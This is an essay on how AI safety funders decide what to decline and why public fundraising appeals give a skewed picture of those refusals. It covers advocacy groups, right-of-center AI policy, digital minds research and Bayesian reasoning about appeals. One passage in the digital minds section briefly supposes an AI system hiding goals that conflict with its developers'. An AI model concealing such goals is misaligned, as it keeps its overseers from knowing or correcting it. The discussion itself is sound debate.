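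Open Philanthropy also funded some advocacy, recommending a large Good Ventures grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that supported more moderate bills than CAIP did. Outside AI, Coefficient Giving says its early grants to organizers and advocates for more housebuilding made it the largest funder of that young movement. At the time, academics had made the case against restrictive zoning, but almost no one was pressing politicians about it. Green-Lowe believed AI governance was in much the same position.

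Coefficient Giving's current position on AI campaigning is less clear. Its call for AI governance proposals, which closed in January 2026, offered money for research, training, policy, law and international coordination, typically $200,000 to $2 million a year. It also offered organizations general support that could cover some advocacy. Later in 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced a new head of AI policy work in Washington, but its example grantees were research groups, not campaigns.

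According to the same announcement, Coefficient Giving would keep declining even good proposals so that it could concentrate on the most important ones. Its main constraint was staff time. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it had to close one call for proposals to free staff for other work. A small campaign group could therefore miss out on funding because it takes a long time to assess, even if nobody at Coefficient Giving objects to campaigning.

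### The campaigns of 2026

PauseAI Global, which is legally separate from PauseAI US, supports national groups in more than 15 countries. In mid-2026 it said it had money only until October. It had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and needed about $300,000 a year to survive, $1 million to grow as planned, or $3.5 million to expand much faster. It described its work as badly neglected but did not say which funders, if any, had turned it down, so its small budget is weak evidence that funders refused it.

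PauseAI Global argued that legislators who already accept that AI is dangerous do nothing because their voters are not asking them to act. It wanted to organize those voters before a crisis, much as CAIP had wanted to have a bill ready. One critic replied that donors could not judge the organization without a fuller account of its history with PauseAI US, and PauseAI Global promised to provide one.

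ControlAI, which wants governments to ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), asked for far more. Its appeal, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, also said that $500 million a year would raise the chance to about 30 percent. By these figures, the first 10 percentage points would cost an average of $5 million a year each, and the next 20 would cost about $22.5 million each. The $50 million alone would be two and a half times the former CAIP employee's estimate of all spending on direct advocacy.

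Readers objected that the probabilities rested mostly on gut feeling. Two of ControlAI's authors had each considered the obstacles to a ban and independently guessed about 10 percent, but colleagues who share a plan and a view of politics are likely to make similar errors. The authors changed the title after the complaints, though one of them said that any forecast of public opinion and diplomacy would depend on such guesses.

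Another reader thought that successfully raising awareness could be harmful, because early warnings about AI had helped persuade people to found OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that politicians might likewise respond by racing to build AI for military power and social control. ControlAI replied that the entrepreneurs and researchers had continued doing what they already did. It argued that many people share in a democracy's decisions, so well-informed institutions should be more cautious.

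ControlAI had more evidence about its ability to recruit politicians than about the chance of a ban. It reported that more than 110 British lawmakers, about half of those it briefed, had supported its campaign by the end of 2025. It also reported that people in Britain and the United States had used its tools to send their lawmakers over 160,000 messages. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compared ControlAI's recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns and concluded that further funding was likely to be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. That conclusion assumes that lawmakers' support will lead to effective laws, and eventually to an international agreement.

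### What funders decline

The table brings together what is known about five funders. It includes Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored a California AI safety bill.

| Funder | Advocacy it funded | Advocacy it declined |
|---|---|---|
| SFF | AI Policy Institute, CAIP, Encode, PauseAI US | PauseAI US in the 2024 main round |
| Open Philanthropy | Americans for Responsible Innovation, housing campaigns | CAIP in 2025; PauseAI US, according to Elmore |
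| FLI | Encode, PauseAI US | None known |
| Long-Term Future Fund | No 501(c)(4) group in its public grants | CAIP in 2025 |
| Longview Philanthropy | No 501(c)(4) group in its public grants, though it publishes few | CAIP in 2025 |

Large funders as a group clearly do not refuse all advocacy. Some may avoid 501(c)(4) groups, for legal reasons or by preference, but none of the reasons Green-Lowe reported concerned CAIP's tax status. The best explanation for why funders turned CAIP down is that they had lost confidence in it in particular and held advocates to a higher standard than researchers. The evidence for this is secondhand, and a few of the eight funders may have given up on politics altogether.

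Elmore's account is the main evidence that a large funder ruled out a pause campaign. FLI's grant and SFF's earlier support show that other institutions did not. Dustin Moskovitz's position appears to have changed, or at least to be more flexible than Elmore's account of Open Philanthropy suggests. In 2026 he gave $10 million to MIRI, which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence.

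MIRI makes that case mainly through writing and policy work, so the gift doesn't show whether Moskovitz or Coefficient Giving would pay for street protests. A pause campaigner could test this by applying for funding for a project without protests. If Coefficient Giving funded that project but declined to fund the same group's demonstrations, its objection would be to the tactic rather than the demand.

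## Politically awkward projects

A project is politically awkward for a funder when supporting it has drawbacks besides the expense, such as damage to the funder's reputation, lost political influence, or time spent answering critics. These drawbacks vary by funder: a prominent Democratic donor may find it awkward to support a conservative think tank, while a Republican donor may not. A refusal on these grounds is therefore stronger evidence about the fit between project and donor than about the project itself.

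In June 2024, Dustin Moskovitz gave two examples of the burdens of giving, apart from the money itself. He was anxious about retribution for his political work that year, but accepted this because he believed in the work. He had also thought at length about funding insect welfare, and was still not convinced that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs. He wrote that Good Ventures had pulled back from areas "somewhere in the intersection of low conviction + highest pain potential". By that test, an awkward project could keep its funding if Moskovitz believed in it strongly enough.

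### Right-of-center AI policy

In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund any policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He thought this was because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and did not want to be connected to anything associated with the right. He worried that policy groups would avoid working with Republicans to protect their funding, which would make AI a more partisan issue. He labeled the comment speculation and said he had pieced the claim together from things he had heard.

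The claim came up again that November, when Tremlett (2024) asked organizations, in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, what had happened to them since the exits. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold and Manifund, replied by reposting Habryka's comment. Zachary Robinson, who led the Centre for Effective Altruism and had once worked at Open Philanthropy, quoted its sentence about policy and answered, "This is false."

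Robinson gave no evidence, and Habryka objected to what he saw as an argument from authority. Habryka said several people at or close to Open Philanthropy had agreed that it was very hesitant to fund anything associated with the right. He suggested a milder statement that he thought Robinson actually believed: Open Philanthropy had become much more hesitant about right-leaning groups but had no absolute rule against them.

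Habryka's view was close to that. He had already clarified that Open Philanthropy did fund explicitly bipartisan work, such as Horizon, which places fellows with technical expertise in government. He predicted that Horizon would risk losing its funding if it became publicly linked with Republicans, but that a link with Democrats would not carry the same risk. Robinson was therefore right that the sentence was false if read literally. The remaining dispute was about how strong the reluctance was.

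Other participants looked for right-leaning grantees. Max Nadeau pointed to Civita, a Norwegian think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded to work with conservative lawmakers on building right-of-center support for foreign aid. Habryka replied that he had been writing about American politics. Another commenter listed three grants to the Niskanen Center for immigration policy work and a 2021 criminal justice reform grant to a center at the American Conservative Union, which runs CPAC. The commenter described Niskanen as centrist with a libertarian bent and said that most of the groups in the criminal justice program appeared to lean left.

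The grant to the American Conservative Union is the best of these counterexamples because the group is plainly conservative and American. But the grant came about two years before the change in Moskovitz's attitude that Habryka described. It also funded conservative support for a cause that many on the left shared, so a Democratic donor could easily defend it. A right-of-center AI group might campaign for policies such a donor opposes, or help politicians he is trying to defeat. Grants for immigration, prisons or foreign aid therefore show that Open Philanthropy had no general rule against working with conservatives, but they are weak evidence of whether Good Ventures would fund conservative AI policy work in 2024.

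Habryka also gave OpenAI's o1-preview model a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants and asked whether any had gone to a right-of-center political organization in the United States. It found none. Jeff Kaufman, another forum user, asked whether it would also find no left-of-center ones, so Habryka checked. The model counted 11 out of 151, about 7 percent, including grants to two groups campaigning for more housebuilding, a trade association for plant-based food, and several global health projects. None of the 11 concerned AI. One reader objected that the housebuilding campaigns were neither very left nor very right, and Habryka conceded that the model's answer was not great.

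The strength of this check depends on how many of the 11 grants count as political. Suppose four-fifths of the plausible grantees lean left and Open Philanthropy ignores politics when choosing among them. The chance that 11 independent choices would all lean left is 0.8¹¹, or about 9 percent. If only the three grants to organizations founded by Democratic politicians count, the chance is 0.8³, or about 51 percent, and the result means almost nothing. The spreadsheet was also the wrong place to look for some conservative grants, because Open Philanthropy was sending conservative AI proposals to other donors and generally left out grants it had advised those donors to make.

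Luke Muehlhauser soon supplied better evidence. He wrote that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He said the boundary was fuzzy, might move, and fell well short of the aversion Habryka had claimed. His statement is strong evidence that a limit existed, because he was defending his organization and had little reason to invent one. It is weaker evidence that the limit was narrow, because he did not say which kinds of advocacy it covered.

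Muehlhauser also argued that the limit should not change what people did. Most people in AI policy leaned left, so he considered work with conservative audiences especially urgent and neglected. His team had looked for such work for years and regularly recommended it to other donors. He said these donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for it, but his team had found only a few proposals good enough to recommend. He said Good Ventures itself funded plenty of work engaging Republicans, including Horizon's, and that its grantees would probably do more of it after the 2024 election.

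One participant in the LessWrong discussion was more tolerant than Habryka of funders "playing politics" but thought many of Open Philanthropy's bipartisan grantees were in practice quite left-leaning. The participant suggested asking what share of a group's staff were Republicans. This is a rough test, and the participant accepted that an almost entirely Democratic staff could sometimes do real bipartisan work.

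Habryka did not believe that good proposals were scarcer than money. He thought Muehlhauser's team had not met most of the people who could do good work on the political right, partly because of Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' earlier choices. He knew of one or two such projects that had eventually found funding, and he thought Open Philanthropy had slightly hindered them. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had considered those projects weak.

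Both men could be right about what they had seen. If the field's largest funder won't fund a kind of work, fewer people will leave their jobs to start organizations that do it. Muehlhauser would then receive few good proposals and correctly report a shortage, even though the limit had helped cause it. But the shortage could also arise because few conservatives with policy experience were worried about catastrophic risks from AI, which would have little to do with Good Ventures. Seeing how many new groups appear once the limit loosens would help distinguish these explanations.

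### Research on digital minds

In June 2024 Alexander Berger wrote publicly that Good Ventures was not planning to fund research on digital minds, which supporters also call work on AI moral patienthood, although his staff had been interested in exploring it. He named no other field, and he asked other interested funders to get in touch.

Todd listed digital sentience among the work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding, but Berger called it a "new potential focus area". It therefore seems to fall under the part of the June announcement in which Good Ventures said it would enter no new causes by default, rather than the part about exits. Good Ventures had notified the grantees immediately affected by its exits, but a group still hoping for a first grant may have heard nothing, and its funding history would not show that it had been refused.

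Research on digital minds had received some money before. According to Longterm Wiki's *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy recommended CAN$266,200 for a project on AI consciousness and moral patienthood. Longterm Wiki's *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* lists a companion grant of CAN$295,900 to Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The two grants totaled about US$448,000. Both came from Open Philanthropy's program on risks from advanced AI, so this research could once get money without a program of its own.

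Explaining his reasons in the June discussion, Moskovitz said he worried that work on digital minds encouraged people to think AI safety was about "Terminator scenarios", in which machines become conscious and turn on humanity, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He later said he had not meant to argue against the research and considered digital minds worthy of moral concern. As he understood it, the field did not yet need much money. He hoped it would find a funder who would also take on the intellectual and communications work, because AI safety already took up all the time he had.

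Participants disagreed about how much bad publicity the research would attract. Habryka would have been very surprised if it led to damaging publicity. Another participant had found that even highly educated friends thought it strange to spend money on the welfare of future AI minds. This participant could easily imagine a hostile article accusing rich people in Silicon Valley of caring more about robots than about people suffering now.

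Another objection was that Good Ventures' withdrawal might not protect the wider movement, because other funders might be less careful about publicity and journalists could still connect their grants to AI safety. Moskovitz replied that spreading projects across funders reduced some of the risks some of the time.

Some participants also questioned whether the research was worth doing yet. One argued that most of it could wait until AI systems were advanced enough to help answer the questions, and thought current systems were unlikely to suffer much. Someone else compared this to putting off animal welfare until factory farms were already producing cheap food and would be hard to close. Another participant thought the research could also make AI safer, because developers who knew what an AI system wanted might be able to offer it a deal for revealing that its goals conflicted with theirs.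 Skeptics doubted that an AI would believe such an offer. Moskovitz did not base his decision on any of these arguments, so another donor would have to weigh them independently.

Other institutions began funding work on digital minds while Good Ventures was still closed to it. In May 2025, *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (zdgroff, 2025) announced a consortium hosted by Longview Philanthropy, in collaboration with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. It offered research fellowships, fellowships for people changing careers, and money for applied projects. An organization could have correctly said that summer that Good Ventures would not fund digital minds, but not that no large funder would.

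### Manifold, Manifund and Manifest

In November 2024, Chen wrote that Manifold, Manifund and Manifest had never received money from Open Philanthropy. Manifold is a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events. Manifund, which grew out of Manifold, hosts regrantors and public proposals. Manifest is a related forecasting conference.

He had two guesses about why. At first, he thought, Open Philanthropy found the projects too "illegible", meaning it was hard to see what they were or how to judge them. By the time they were better established and Open Philanthropy had a full-time grantmaker for forecasting, he speculated, it considered them too great a risk to its reputation, partly because of the speakers at Manifest.

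Chen was well placed to know that the money had not come, but not why. He did not say which of the projects had applied, or when. His first guess has nothing to do with politics, since any large funder would find a young and unusual project hard to assess. Another, simpler possible reason in Manifold's case is that it is a company and can raise money from investors.

Moskovitz's comments give some support to the guess about speakers. When he complained that the rationality community had welcomed people with the most fringe opinions, one participant wondered whether he meant a controversial guest at Manifest. Moskovitz did not confirm that, but replied that rationalists made room for such people even in "guest" spaces. The same participant had supposed that Open Philanthropy provided most of Manifest's money, which Chen's account contradicts. Outsiders can evidently be wrong about who funds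 a conference, as well as about why someone declined to.

A commenter replying to Chen thought the objection was to racist views about human biology, not to conservative politics. If so, the projects have little in common with conservative think tanks, and Good Ventures could become open to right-of-center policy work without being more willing to fund Manifest. None of the three projects had received money by November 2024, but the reason is unknown.

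### The update of October 2025

On 1 October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures had changed its position on some of this work. The table compares what was known of its position in 2024 with his announcement.

| Work | Position in 2024 | Position from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Not planning to fund | Open to work that Open Philanthropy recommends |
| Right-of-center AI policy | Closed to some kinds of advocacy | Open to a wider range, case by case |
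| Macrostrategy | Apparently restricted | Open to a wider range, case by case |
| Rationality community building | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Farmed invertebrates and wild animals | Excluded | Not mentioned |

Berger gave macrostrategy as an example of "a couple other smaller areas", so an area he did not mention may have reopened too. His phrase "a wider range" suggests that Good Ventures had already been considering some right-of-center proposals, which fits Muehlhauser's account better than Habryka's original claim. Berger did not expect the change to matter much in practice, since his staff were directing more and more money from other donors. His staff had not yet decided which team should handle digital minds or whether to invite applications.

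The next day, while arguing for more funders, Coefficient Giving still used conservative AI policy groups as an example of work that might not suit Good Ventures. This is compatible with the update, because a funder that decides case by case will still turn some groups down. Coefficient Giving also pointed out that right-of-center groups benefit from recognizably right-of-center donors. A conservative group might therefore do better raising money elsewhere even if Good Ventures were willing to fund it, and the lack of a grant would then reflect the group's own choice.

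There is little public evidence that the update led to new grants. Around the turn of 2026, *Digital minds in 2025*, a review of the field, reported only that Good Ventures "appears now open" to work Coefficient Giving recommends. In July 2026, *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (zdgroff, 2026) invited another set of applications, this time also covering the legal position of AI systems. The call is evidence of Longview's continued interest, but it doesn't show that Good Ventures made a grant.

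Within weeks of the update, Good Ventures declined to fund Forethought, although Coefficient Giving was recommending it to others. This is the clearest known decision in macrostrategy since the update. Moskovitz's best-known 2026 gifts to groups that Good Ventures had once excluded went to MIRI and, through SFF, to Lightcone. Both groups belong to the rationality community, which Berger had not mentioned.

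Open Philanthropy's own judgment may also limit what the update achieves. In a comment on *Bandwidth rules everything around me*, the podcast episode in which Habryka criticized the organization, a listener took him to believe that it would make good grants in AI welfare and right-wing policy if Good Ventures allowed it to. Habryka replied that he did not believe this. He thought Good Ventures' limits were important, but that Open Philanthropy had also made serious mistakes of its own. If he is right, the staff's opinion of some conservative AI groups will keep them unfunded even after the limits loosen.

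### When a refusal goes out of date

An appeal that accurately reports a funder's refusal can still mislead donors if the funder's policy changes before the next appeal. Suppose a digital minds group wrote in its December 2024 annual appeal that Good Ventures did not fund its field. That would have been correct until the end of September 2025. For the next two months or so, until the group wrote a new appeal, donors would have been reading about a policy that no longer existed.

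The reopening was also easy to miss. Good Ventures announced its exits on its website, and Berger discussed them in a forum post. He announced the new policy more than 15 months later, in a comment under that post. Twelve days after that, a forum user reposted the comment because some people seemed not to have seen it. Berger's original post now has a note at the top pointing to the update, but an old appeal or a copied list of excluded causes may not mention it.

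A claim that was true when an appeal came out can also mislead donors later. Lightcone's December 2025 appeal, which claimed there was a blacklist at Coefficient Giving, was still collecting donations in June 2026. After Moskovitz's 2026 grant through SFF, donors who relied only on the appeal would have misjudged whether his money could reach Lightcone.

A funder's refusal can also continue after the funding gap has closed. Tremlett gave the example of Wild Animal Initiative, which explained how Good Ventures' exit had affected it and later announced that The Navigation Fund would fill the gap through 2026. Good Ventures had not changed its mind, but a donor responding to the first account would have been trying to fill a gap that another institution had already covered. If nobody renews that commitment, Good Ventures' 2024 refusal could leave the group short of money again in 2027.

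## Why public appeals give a biased sample of refusals

Even if every public appeal were accurate and up to date, together they could misrepresent what funders decline, because most organizations that funders turn down never publish an appeal, and the ones that do are unusual. Collecting more appeals would not fix this selection bias. It also would not fix errors about why funders said no, which applicants can make because they see little of the decision and find some explanations more welcome than others.

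### Which organizations appeal

An organization is more likely to publicize a refusal if it has an audience, no other funder has replaced the money, and it has little to lose by naming the funder. Lightcone met all three conditions in 2024. It runs the website where many of its likely donors spend time, nobody had replaced Good Ventures' funding, and it expected no more money from Good Ventures whatever it wrote. A university laboratory that hopes to apply again next year may meet none of these conditions.

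An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose funders refuse 75 percent of grant applicants in each of two fields. Half of the refused applicants in field A appeal to the public, but only 5 percent of those in field B do.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 40 | 160 |
| Refusals | 30 | 120 |
| Share of refused applicants that appeal | 50% | 5% |
| Public appeals | 15 | 6 |
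| Appeals per 100 applicants | 37.5 | 3.75 |

Field A looks ten times as neglected per applicant as field B, although funders refused applicants in both fields at the same rate. The bias can even hide a higher refusal rate in B. If funders refused only half of A's applicants and 90 percent of B's, A would produce 10 appeals and B about 7. Field A would still look more than five times as neglected per applicant.

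The number of appeals per applicant is the refusal rate multiplied by the share of refused applicants that appeal. Dividing the number of appeals by that share would correct the bias. For field A, 15 ÷ 0.5 gives 30 refusals, and for field B, 6 ÷ 0.05 gives 120. But nobody seems to have measured that share for any part of AI safety, so comparing the number of appeals from each field reveals little about how often funders refuse applicants in it.

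Agent foundations offers a small example. AFFINE's organizer had called its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) small. SFF's 2025 announcement lists two grants to AFFINE, of $79,000 and $165,000, as well as $593,000 for a research program named after Sam Eisenstat, who later joined Resolution. Someone who looked only for complaints would have found AFFINE's and missed the program that received more than twice as much.

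### What applicants know about a refusal

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives no feedback to applicants it does not recommend for funding, and sometimes there is little reason for the decision.

Zvi Mowshowitz described how he evaluated well over 100 applications in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Zvi, 2024). He read most of them once, looked at some of the supporting documents, and decided they were very unlikely to meet his bar. He apologized to people with great projects that he might have supported with more time to investigate. He was most confident when someone he trusted was involved or vouched for the work, and he acknowledged that this favored insiders.

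Some of Mowshowitz's other reasons would have been hard for an applicant to guess. He gave much less weight to programs that recruit and train people, partly because he expected other evaluators to support them. He also placed less value on large grants to METR, because he thought it could raise money elsewhere and wanted to save his budget for groups that could not. An applicant might conclude from such a decision that SFF disliked its work, when the evaluator had expected someone else to fund it.

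The outcome also depends on who the evaluators are. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had a main panel of six and two panels of three, one focused on freedom and the other on fairness. According to SFF's breakdown, AI Safety Camp's entire $200,000 came from the freedom panel. That panel also recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, while the main panel recommended $12,000. Some of the difference may be because a grant from one panel made a grant from another less necessary. Even so, with three different people on the freedom panel, AI Safety Camp might have received nothing for the same application. SFF encourages unsuccessful applicants to try again partly because each round brings in new evaluators.

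### Why applicants may prefer a flattering explanation

People tend to take credit for their successes and blame other people or circumstances for their failures. Psychologists call this self-serving attribution, or the self-serving bias. *Immune to Situation* describes a common way of studying it. Participants work on an unfamiliar task, and the experimenters tell them at random that they succeeded or failed. They have no clear evidence about the cause, so they have to supply their own explanation.

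An applicant with an unexplained refusal is in a similar position. But the strength of the self-serving bias varies with age, culture and situation. According to *The foreign language effect on the self-serving bias*, meta-analyses find that the bias is strong on average, but that Western Europeans outside the United Kingdom show one of the weakest forms of it. It is therefore hard to say how strong it would be among the founders of AI safety groups.

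People may also start with a harsher explanation of a refusal and then soften it. In the experiments in *Automatic Ability Attribution after Failure*, participants blamed their own ability more when they had fewer mental resources to spare. The researchers concluded that people blame their ability automatically and then deliberately play it down. If the same is true of fundraisers, a carefully drafted appeal may contain a more flattering explanation than a quick comment on the day of the refusal. Fundraising is very different from laboratory tasks, though, and colleagues who read the draft could either correct the explanation or reinforce it.

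Organizations also have a financial incentive to say that a funder does not support their kind of work, which gives other donors a reason to step in, rather than that the funder thought other groups were better, which could put those donors off. Some organizations, including CAIP, report being judged less favorably than other groups anyway. The head of One for the World, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, said it had lost Open Philanthropy's support partly because it had not met the benchmark set by more established groups.

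### How far an appeal should change a donor's mind

Suppose a donor thinks below-bar refusals are four times as common as categorical exclusions. Before reading an appeal, the donor puts the odds of exclusion at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. The applicant then claims that the funder excluded its whole field.

How much the claim should matter depends on how often applicants would make it if it were false. Suppose 80 percent of excluded applicants would make it, as would 40 percent of those that fell below the bar. The claim is then twice as likely if it is true, so the odds of exclusion double to 1 to 2, a probability of 33 percent. Exclusion is now more plausible but still less likely than a below-bar refusal. If self-serving attribution were so strong that both groups made the claim equally often, it would not change the odds.

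If the funder then confirms the exclusion, and a confirmation is 50 times as likely when the exclusion is real as when it isn't, the odds rise from 1:2 to 25:1, or a probability of about 96 percent. Lightcone's donors were in roughly this position after Moskovitz confirmed that he was excluding the rationality community. The factors of 2 and 50 are invented, but they illustrate why a funder's own statement deserves much more weight than an applicant's.

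Multiplying the two factors assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the true reason for the refusal. If one already knew why the funder had declined, the applicant's claim would not help to predict whether the funder would confirm it. This assumption would fail if the applicant merely repeated the funder's announcement. The appeal would then add no evidence, and the odds would be 12.5 to 1 instead of 25 to 1, which would lower the probability only slightly, to 93 percent.

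Independence matters much more when the evidence consists of several weak claims. Five independent appeals, each twice as likely if the exclusion is real, would raise the odds that it is real from 1:4 to 8:1, or 89 percent. If all five organizations had heard the same rumor, their appeals would together count as only one, and the odds would rise to 1:2. Claims about Open Philanthropy did spread this way, as when Chen reposted Habryka's partly secondhand comment.

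A funder's statement can also warrant a factor smaller than 50, because telling an applicant that its project is outside the funder's area is kinder than telling it that the project is weak. Suppose a funder gives the kinder reason to half of the applicants whose projects are outside its area and to a tenth of those whose projects it finds too weak. The statement is then only five times as likely if the project really is outside the area, which would bring the odds to 2.5 to 1, or a probability of 71 percent.

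The example also leaves out the other reasons a project may go unfunded. Mowshowitz's account suggests that funders often refuse applications because they read them in a hurry. If the donor began with odds of 1 to 4 to 5 for exclusion, a below-bar refusal and lack of time, the appeal would change them to 2 to 4 to 5. The probability of exclusion would then be 18 percent, just over half the figure from the simpler calculation.

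### Refusals that never lead to an appeal

Public appeals can make exclusions look more common than they are when organizations give self-serving explanations for being refused. They can also make exclusions look rarer, because an organization that still hopes for a grant has good reason to keep quiet and not annoy the funder.

In the comment that Chen reposted in Tremlett's thread, Habryka speculated that Open Philanthropy wanted grantees who would not cause it public trouble. He thought it would never say so directly, and that groups that missed the hint would get less and less money. Elsewhere he wrote that several organizations had received strong hints that they could lose all their funding if they started work in certain areas. He did not name the organizations, as one would expect if they were afraid to speak, so outsiders cannot check the stories.

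Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it in major ways, including about whether AI posed a catastrophic risk. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy tolerated disagreement about ideas, but weaker evidence about how it would treat a grantee that publicly complained about a refusal. Grantees may also stay quiet out of fear, even if no funder would punish them for complaining.

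Organizations should be most afraid to speak out when one funder supplies most of their budget. The Shrimp Welfare Project, an animal charity, got 80 to 90 percent of its money from Open Philanthropy. By the time its representative discussed losing that funding in Tremlett's thread, The Navigation Fund had already agreed to fill the gap through 2026. The project may have had other reasons for its timing, but speaking out was safer by then.

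Organizations that close are also easy to miss. The refusals CAIP received are public because it appealed for money to stay open. Once a group has shut down, it has no reason to publish an appeal, and its former staff may not want to discuss a refusal publicly if they are applying for jobs at organizations that depend on the same funder.

Projects that nobody proposes are harder still to count. Suppose 100 people want to start groups in a field, and funders would normally refuse 75 and support 25. Then the largest funder announces that it will no longer fund the field. Eighty of them find other work, and the remaining 20 apply to other funders, who refuse 15 and support 5. The refusal rate is still 75 percent, but there are 20 fewer funded groups. The 80 people who never applied would not appear in public appeals or in funders' files.

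### The forum thread of November 2024

The funders had published no list of the organizations that lost Good Ventures' money, so Tremlett tried to identify them all by asking them to describe their own cases, so that donors could find the gaps. Five people answered, and the Shrimp Welfare Project's representative added details in a reply.

| Organization | What the thread contains |
|---|---|
| Manifold, Manifund and Manifest | Never received Open Philanthropy money |
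| Rethink Priorities | Lost support for work on invertebrates and wild animals, and probably on digital sentience |
| Leaf | Short of money partly because Open Philanthropy stopped funding community building among high school students |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | Lost its main funder, but had a replacement through 2026 |
| Arthropoda Foundation | Had not replaced all the money for scientists studying insect welfare |

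Most of these losses were of funding for work on animals. No one gave a firsthand account of losing a grant for technical AI safety research or AI policy. The closest was Rethink Priorities' guess about digital sentience. Manifold and its two related projects had never received the money, so they could not have lost it.

Todd's list from the following month suggests how much the thread missed. None of the six organizations he said Good Ventures had dropped (counting LessWrong and Lightcone as one) posted its own account in the thread. Habryka took part, but only to argue about conservative policy work. Lightcone gave its account in its own appeal later that month, where it could also ask for donations.

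Ecologists use the overlap between two samples to estimate the size of an animal population. If two independent samples of sizes *m* and *n* have *k* animals in common, the population is about *mn*/*k*. The thread and Todd's list had no organizations in common, so this method puts no upper limit on the number of groups that lost money. However, the samples were not independent, because Todd was writing about AI safety while groups working on animal causes were prominent in the thread. That difference would explain some of the lack of overlap.

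How the answers were collected was a larger problem. Answering was voluntary and public, so the funders' staff and friends could read every answer. An organization that said nothing might have lost no money, might not have seen the question, or might have been afraid to answer. The thread also changed subject, and 13 of its 19 comments were in an argument under Chen's answer that was mostly about right-of-center work. In February 2026, two participants were discussing whether people should have marked Robinson's denial as "helpful", but no other organization had reported a loss.

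The grantees directly affected by the exits had heard the news before Good Ventures announced it, so a much better list must already have existed. Even a count by field would have been more informative to donors than the thread.

### SFF's list of next grants

The best published sample of unmet demand comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), because it does not depend on which applicants chose to appeal publicly. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) lists what another $5 million or $10 million would have funded, which SFF calculated by applying its evaluators' existing value curves to a larger budget. The list covers more than 50 projects, about half of which would have received nothing from the first $5 million.

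CAIP is one of them. SFF estimated that CAIP would have received nothing more if SFF had given out an extra $5 million, and $90,000 more if it had given out an extra $10 million, enough to run CAIP for about three weeks. SFF made this estimate months before CAIP's appeal, so the appeal could not have influenced it. The estimate suggests that at least some evaluators saw value in giving CAIP more money but ranked many other uses higher.

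The list is also incomplete, because SFF left out any project whose extra funding would have been both under $100,000 and under 10 percent of its request. The amounts listed for the larger scenario add up to only about $8.1 million of the $10 million, and this rule probably accounts for most of the difference. Many of the listed organizations had received a grant and would have received a larger one, so being on the list does not mean that SFF refused them.

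In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund repeated the exercise with scenarios of $5 million and $15 million. In the larger scenario, METR would have gained $1.21 million and the Foundation for American Innovation $230,000. Good Ventures had dropped the foundation, while METR was an established group with a fast-growing budget. A collection of complaints about exclusion would include shortfalls like the foundation's but miss those like METR's, which was about five times as large.

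### Counting applications and refusals

Calculating a refusal rate also requires the number of applicants. SFF's 2025 announcement lists nearly 90 funded projects but not how many applied. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) breaks down that funding by field, but a field's share could be small because evaluators disliked the field or because few people in it applied.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses speculation grants to filter applications before its main round. It reports that over 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. For a proper count of refusals, SFF would need to publish figures for both stages, sorted by field and including the applications that failed to get a speculation grant.

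The MacArthur Foundation, a large American grantmaker, has published figures on 100&Change, its competition for a $100 million grant. *Percent of Total Applications Invalidated by Reason* gives the number of applicants and the share the foundation disqualified.

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,904 | 755 | 869 |
| Budget too small | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Poor fit for other reasons | 25% | 2% | 2% |
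| Problems with finances | 5% | 28% | 20% |
| Other reasons | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Total disqualified | 58% | 37% | 23% |

In 2019 about 457 applicants asked for too little money. The foundation then required every budget to total $100 million, and the problem disappeared. These figures cover only applications that failed the initial checks, not those that evaluators read and ranked below others. An AI safety funder would need to add categories for projects below its bar, projects it excluded by policy, and projects it had no time to assess. Its figures could then replace the invented odds of 1 to 4 to 5.

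In *David Kristoffersson's Quick takes*, Kristoffersson made a similar suggestion to a funder in AI safety and governance. Grantmakers would score every application on the reasons it did well or badly, then publish statistics. Applicants might also be able to request some of their own scores by automated email. He expected some people to tailor their applications to the scores, but thought this could also improve their projects if the criteria were good. Keeping detailed scores would take scarce grantmaker time, but he thought a funder could start with a few figures from its existing records.

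Publishing the number of refusals raises fewer privacy concerns than publishing the names of refused applicants. SFF asks applicants how much of their information it may disclose and does not share applications beyond its evaluators, advisers and possible funders without permission. A count could still identify applicants in a small field. If only two conservative AI groups applied, a report of two refusals would reveal to anyone who knew the field that both had been refused. The funder could reduce this risk by combining several years or merging small categories.

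EA Funds, which houses the Long-Term Future Fund, lets grantees stay out of its public reports, according to *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*. Someone who compared a full count of applicants with the public list of grants would wrongly count those grantees as refused, so counts of grants should also include those left out of the public reports.

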